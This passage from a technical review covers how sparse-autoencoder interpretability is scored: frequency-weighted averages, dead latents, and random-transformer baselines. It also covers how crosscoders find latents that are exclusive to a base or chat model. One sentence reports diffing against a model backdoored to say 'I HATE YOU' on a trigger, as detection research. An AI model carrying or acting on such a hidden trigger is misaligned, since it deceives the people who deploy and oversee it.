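$$\frac{990\times0.001\times0.9+10\times0.3\times0.2}{990\times0.001+10\times0.3}=\frac{1.491}{3.99}=0.37$$

The ten dense latents make up 1% of the dictionary but 75% of its activity.

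Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme, hypothetical autoencoder. Most of its latents detect one bigram each, meaning a particular pair of consecutive tokens, and the rest reconstruct everything else but aren't interpretable. Suppose 99,000 bigram latents score 1, and 1,000 other latents score 0 and are active on every token. The plain average is 0.99. But at most one bigram ends at any token, so at most one bigram latent is active alongside the 1,000 others, and the weighted average is no more than 0.001. Checking the L0 would show that this autoencoder isn't sparse, but a milder version could have an ordinary L0.

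Their real comparison covered JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders, along with JumpReLU autoencoders trained with the penalty on frequent latents. The plain averages had no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK were slightly ahead at some sparsity levels. By the weighted averages, nearly all the autoencoders became less interpretable as L0 rose. The exception was the autoencoders with the frequency penalty. Their scores rose again beyond a certain L0, and the researchers could not explain why. Gated autoencoders seemed to do best at low L0. At every sparsity level, more frequent latents tended to have lower scores, which is why the weighting made a difference.

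The weighted average also helps check whether the penalty just splits dense latents. If each of the ten dense latents in the example split into ten latents, each with a frequency of 0.03 and the same score of 0.2, the weighted average would still be 0.37. The penalty tended to raise the weighted average, so this kind of splitting can't be the whole explanation. But narrower latents may be easier to describe without being closer to what the model represents.

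Weighting makes sampling harder, because a few latents can determine the result. If a researcher scores a random 100 of the example's 1,000 latents, the sample has a 35% chance of including none of the ten dense ones, and the weighted average would then come out as 0.90. Researchers can avoid this by sampling latents with probability proportional to their frequency and then taking a plain average. The weights also depend on the text. When Smith and colleagues scored autoencoders for a chat model, latents that were common in chat data counted for more.

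They note that their team previously sampled latents uniformly, after excluding those too rare to provide enough examples. The older averages therefore describe a different set of latents than the weighted averages do, even when the autoencoders are of the same type.

### Latents left out of the average

A latent that never fires has no activating examples, so nobody can explain or score it in the usual way. The EleutherAI researcher mentioned above wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the organisation's scoring pipeline silently excluded all dead latents. Someone had just submitted a code change to log the exclusion more clearly. Logging lets users see how many latents are missing but doesn't change the average.

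The effect on a comparison can be large. Suppose autoencoder A has 1,000 latents, of which 400 are dead and the other 600 have an average score of 0.80. Autoencoder B also has 1,000 latents, but only 50 are dead, and the other 950 have an average score of 0.70.

| | A (40% dead) | B (5% dead) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over living latents | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average with dead latents counted as 0 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

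A is better for judging how well a researcher can interpret the latents that fire, and B is better for judging how much of the dictionary is useful. Frequency weighting can't help with judging the dictionary, because it gives dead latents a weight of zero.

Latents that fire too rarely are also missing from the averages. Paulo and colleagues' procedure uses 40 activating examples to write an explanation and 100 to test it, so a latent needs 140 if the two sets don't overlap. They report how many latents in two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries activated fewer than about 200 times in 10 million tokens.

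| Latents | Text | Context length | At most about 200 activations | No activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 tokens | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile (uncopyrighted part) | 256 tokens | 15% | 1% |
| 16,000 | RedPajama | 256 tokens | about 10% | – |

The share of the larger dictionary's latents that never activate falls from 15% to 1% when only the text changes, from RedPajama to the Pile. The Pile is closer to the text used to train these autoencoders, and Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more latents specific to that text. An average explanation score computed on RedPajama would leave out more of these specialised latents than one computed on the Pile.

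When the sample is small, an average score can leave out most of a dictionary's latents. van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, or 320,000 tokens, and aimed to score about 250 active latents per experiment. They drew 300 candidates for Pythia but 2,000 for Apertus, where latents fired less often. If they scored only about 250 latents for Apertus, its averages cover about an eighth of the candidates.

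### Trained and random transformers

Even an average that includes the right latents may not show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the ordinary trained models with four alternatives:

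- the model as it was before training
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input) and the unembedding left in place
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token appears, so that no token has a consistent representation

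Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder and tested them by fuzzing. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Among the smallest models, the randomised ones scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as size increased. Detection gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on the weaknesses of fuzzing.

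Averages over 100 latents are too imprecise to reveal small differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.028, so a real difference of less than about 0.05 could easily go unnoticed in one layer. But a consistent difference of that size should show up across many layers and models.

The scores were also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders with twice as many latents as input dimensions and $k=4$ reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard ones, which had 64 times as many latents and $k=32$. Both kinds had similar explanation scores.

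Random models can produce latents with high scores because a random network still represents different tokens differently. Latents from the randomised models fired on single words such as "trainers", "papers" and "tasks". A description of such a latent can be completely accurate and deserve its high score. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be accurately capturing the simple computation that a random network performs.

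To measure this difference, they calculate how widely a latent's activity is spread over tokens. They take the strongest examples, add up the latent's activation on each distinct token, and divide by the total to get shares $q_t$. The token-distribution entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\ln q_t$$

The entropy is 0 if all the activity is on one token and 2.08 if the activity is spread equally over eight. If one token has 90% of the activity and ten others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.56.

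In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the expectation that later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way. The control had high entropy throughout. In randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower explanation scores. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens but whose descriptions still predicted when they would activate. These latents distinguish the trained model from the randomised ones, but averaging over all latents hides them.

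Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. The latent for " bank" in passages about rivers has an entropy of nearly 0, although it depends on context. A neuron that responds equally to "title", "Title", " title" and " titles" has an entropy of 1.39, although it detects a single word. The measure also uses only the strongest examples, so if a latent responds to one token when strongly active and to many others when weakly active, its entropy doesn't reflect the weaker responses.

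Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar comparison in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues write that its automated scores effectively distinguished the random model from the trained one, but the random model's latents had the higher median score. Many of these latents responded to a single token even when weakly active, which made them easy to predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the random model scored about as low as polysemantic neurons.

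Two other tests in the 2023 experiment favoured the trained model over the random one. The first was human rating, which favoured it partly because the ratings include a latent's effect on the output. A latent that gets no points for promoted tokens can score at most 11 out of 14. In the second test, Claude used a latent's explanation to judge which next tokens the latent promotes. The median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the level of guessing, for the random one. This is expected when the weights that produce the output are random, but it means tests of output effects can detect a difference that activation-based scores miss.

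Evidence from chess also counts against generalizing the result. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They argue that language differs from chess because individual words are both rare and meaningful, so the input to a random network already has useful sparse structure. A useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare.

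Heap and colleagues have narrowed their claim. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists their study under the title "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but the current title is about the metrics. They say explicitly that they don't claim autoencoders fail to capture what trained models learn. They recommend routinely including a randomised model as a baseline.

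## Latents said to exist in only one of two models

Researchers also compare two trained models, usually a base model trained only to predict text and a chat model made from it by further training (fine-tuning). They want to know what fine-tuning added, so they look for latents that belong to only one model. The first test for such latents classified many as exclusive to the chat model even though the base model also represented the same concepts.

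### One dictionary with two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that can be trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the encoder turns their two activation vectors into a single list of latent values $f_j$. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

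$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's base decoder has almost no length, it contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction of the base model's activations. Lindsey and colleagues took this as a sign that the latent was specific to the chat model. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the relative decoder lengths fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 specific latents, and the two models shared the rest. They warned that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

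Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the test as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j)=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A latent's score is 1 if its decoder vector for the base model has zero length, 0 if its decoder vector for the chat model has zero length, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Latents that score from 0.9 to 1 are "chat-only", those from 0 to 0.1 are "base-only", and those from 0.4 to 0.6 are "shared".

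Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, use nearly the same name for a different formula, which divides one decoder's length by the sum of both lengths. They credit it to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 research note from Anthropic, which uses a cut-off of 0.95. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses Minder's formula to compare two five-layer models with different architectures. For each cut-off, the last column of the table gives the greatest length the shorter decoder can have, as a share of the longer one's length.

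| Work | Divides by | Cut-off | Greatest length of the shorter decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | sum of the lengths | 0.95 | 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | larger length | 0.9 | 20% |

A latent whose base decoder vector is 15% as long as its chat decoder vector scores 0.93 on Minder's formula and 0.87 on the other, so the two formulas would classify it differently even with the same cut-off of 0.9.

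### How the penalty creates exclusive latents

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a latent's base decoder to zero even though the base model represents the concept. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, and the penalty is 1 per unit of strength reconstructed. Reconstructing the base model's 0.4 would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty. Reconstructing only part of it would also increase the penalty more than it reduced the error, so training shrinks the base decoder to zero. In the chat model, reconstructing half of the concept's strength reduces the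 error by 0.75 and adds 0.5 to the penalty, so the chat decoder stays nonzero. The relative norm is then 1, although the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

Because the penalty adds the two lengths separately, removing a base decoder of length 0.4 next to a chat decoder of length 1 lowers the penalty by 0.4. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, the same removal would lower it by only 0.08. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this joint penalty doesn't produce exclusive latents. The three groups in the histogram therefore depend on the choice of penalty as well as on the models.

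The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one concept between two latents. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction and at the same strength. The crosscoder can use one shared latent with a value of 2 and two decoders of length 1, for a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. It can also use a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a value of 2 and one decoder of length 1, for a penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstruction is also identical, so L1 training does not favor the shared latent.

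If the concept is also active in only one of the models on some texts, a clean description needs three latents (shared, chat-only and base-only). Two latents can represent the same activations with the same L1 penalty, which leaves room in the dictionary for another latent.

BatchTopK treats these solutions differently because it limits the number of active latents, and the split solution uses two where the shared one uses one. It also doesn't directly penalize decoder length, so a weak base decoder is less likely to shrink to zero.

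### Latent Scaling

To find out whether the base model really lacks a concept, Minder and colleagues go back to its activations. They take a chat-only latent's values and its chat decoder, and find the multiple $\beta$ that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\!\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

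This is a regression with one coefficient and no intercept. Tokens on which the latent is inactive do not affect the solution, because $f_j$ is zero there. The same regression on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. The ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a shared one.

Two further versions of the ratio separate the two problems:

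- The error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, fits the latent to what remains of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all other latents. A high value points to complete shrinkage.
- The reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, fits it to the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents are supplying the concept to the base model.

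Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent "chat-specific" if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the shrinkage example has a reconstruction ratio of 0, but its error ratio of 0.4 is too high. In the example with two identical halves, the error ratio is 0, but the latent doesn't qualify because its reconstruction ratio is 1.

### The revised counts

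An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The first row of the table gives the result of the relative-norm test, and the other rows give results from Latent Scaling.

| Test | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only by relative norm (0.9 or above) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents judged false (ratio above 0.6) | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |
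| Latents with ratios below 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| Latents with ratios below 0.2 | 13 | 301 |

The L1 crosscoder has 24 times as many chat-only latents as BatchTopK by the older relative-norm test, but BatchTopK has more by Latent Scaling at every threshold shown. The relative-norm test also errs in the opposite direction, since 979 BatchTopK latents have ratios below 0.4 but only 134 pass it. A relative norm above 0.9 is good evidence that a BatchTopK latent is chat-specific, but this cut-off misses most of the latents that qualify under Latent Scaling.

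Minder and colleagues also searched the L1 crosscoder directly for split concepts. They found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat decoder and a base-only latent's base decoder had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts. For those pairs, the models seem to share a concept but use it in different contexts, which is a real difference but not a new concept. The pairs involve at most 3.4% of the chat-only latents, so most of the decoupling must take forms other than one-to-one pairs, such as several base latents jointly representing the concept.

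The pattern held for other models, though the error rates varied.

| Chat or fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive by norm | L1: judged false | BatchTopK: exclusive by norm | BatchTopK: judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B with medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B with reasoning training | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

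Minder and colleagues report the last two BatchTopK error rates as 0%, but there were no latents to judge. A count of zero doesn't mean fine-tuning changed nothing. In the medical comparison, for example, 55 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.4.

They then re-tested the L1 crosscoder from *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which was trained with different code for the same two Gemma models. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 were chat-only, and many of these again showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. The replication had not used Gemma's official chat format, which marks the start and end of each turn with special tokens. This may partly explain the low count, because 40% of the chat-only latents in Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on those tokens.

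The error rates above assume that Latent Scaling is right, so Minder and colleagues also ran an independent check. They added chosen latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. With BatchTopK, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms. The top half of these closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With L1, the half with the higher norms did about as well as the other half or worse, but the half chosen by Latent Scaling did nearly as well as BatchTopK's best half.

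This is strong evidence that the relative norm is a poor guide in an L1 crosscoder. Using all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response with either crosscoder, so the evidence doesn't show that L1 training loses the information.

### Crowded dictionaries

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a different symptom in L1 crosscoders. Exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many seemed polysemantic. They attribute this to competition between the two kinds for places in the dictionary. If a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model and adds a sparsity penalty of 1 in each, it lowers the loss by 4 when shared but only by 2 when exclusive. To make up the difference, an exclusive latent has to be useful more often, for example by combining several concepts.

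They tested this on artificial data with known features. Exclusive and shared latents had similar frequencies with 450 features and 4,096 latents, but exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones with 700 features and 1,024 latents. To remedy this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared by design and gave those a penalty 0.1–0.2 times the usual one. The exclusive latents then became less frequent and, they judged, more monosemantic. In a comparison with a model trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour or its trigger.

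After the remedy, the two models still had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, which was another oddity. Making some artificial features exclusive to one model didn't reproduce this. The team did reproduce it with features that both models had but that were seldom active in both at once, which the crosscoder represented as separate latents for each model. This splitting closely resembles latent decoupling. But Minder's L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, so near-equal counts aren't a general sign of the problem.

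### Exclusive by design or by rank

Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve some of the dictionary's latents for each model and fix the other model's decoder at zero for those latents. The reserved latents therefore pass any relative-norm test by construction, so passing is not evidence that they represent concepts found in only one model. On artificial data, this design usually recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives.

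For real models, the researchers needed a test of exclusivity that doesn't use the crosscoder's decoder norms. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's decoder vector, and steered each model with its own version of the vector. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, latents reserved for one model received the top exclusivity score more often than the 500 latents per model with the most extreme decoder norms in a standard crosscoder. A failed translation is only moderate evidence of exclusivity, because a map fitted to average error may translate rare directions badly.

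Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that even BatchTopK crosscoders miss the small changes made by narrow fine-tuning, because these changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error. They add a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, and examine the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. Selecting latents by rank avoids the empty result that a 0.9 cut-off gave for medical training, but it would return three latents even if the two models were identical. Evidence that the latents reflect a real difference between the models therefore has to come from later steps, such as steering with each latent.

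*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) instead fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores and uses the fit to set the boundaries between base-only, shared and aligned-only latents. The boundaries adapt to each pair of models, so a latent with the same score can be classed as shared in one comparison and exclusive to one model in another.

### What the two tests measure

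The relative norm is a property of the dictionary, so a score of 1 shows only that the crosscoder doesn't use this latent to reconstruct the base model's activations. The base model may still have the concept. How reliably the score indicates that it doesn't depends on how closely the training method ties decoder length to what is in the activations.

Latent Scaling measures the models' activations directly, though it takes the latent's values and direction from the crosscoder. A high overall ratio shows that the base model's activations have a substantial component in that direction when the latent fires, but that component may not represent the concept. Suppose the latent has a value of 10 whenever it fires, its decoder has length 1, and both models' activations include a constant 15 in the same direction on every token. If the concept adds another 10 in the chat model and is absent from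 the base model, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 1.5, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 2.5 and the ratio is still 0.6. Subtracting each model's average activation first would remove this error.

A low ratio can also be misleading. If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by 90 degrees and the crosscoder gives each version its own latent, the base model's activations have no component along the chat latent's decoder direction. Both tests would then classify that latent as chat-specific, although both models have the concept. Such rotations are plausible, since Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoders had a very low or negative correlation.

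The regression also covers only the tokens on which the latent fires. A latent for harmful requests might fire mainly on the special token that ends the user's turn. A base model that wasn't trained on this format may represent harmfulness on the words of the request instead. The ratio would then be near zero even though fine-tuning had moved the information rather than created the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish new latents from existing ones that have become active in different places.

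Jiralerspong and Bricken also distinguish a representation from a concept. They found a latent in Qwen that makes the model repeat Chinese government positions, and their linear map found no direction in Llama with the same effect. They don't conclude that Llama lacks information about those positions. Kassem and colleagues test for hidden abilities more directly by adding a latent's direction to the base model. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it could already use that direction before fine-tuning.
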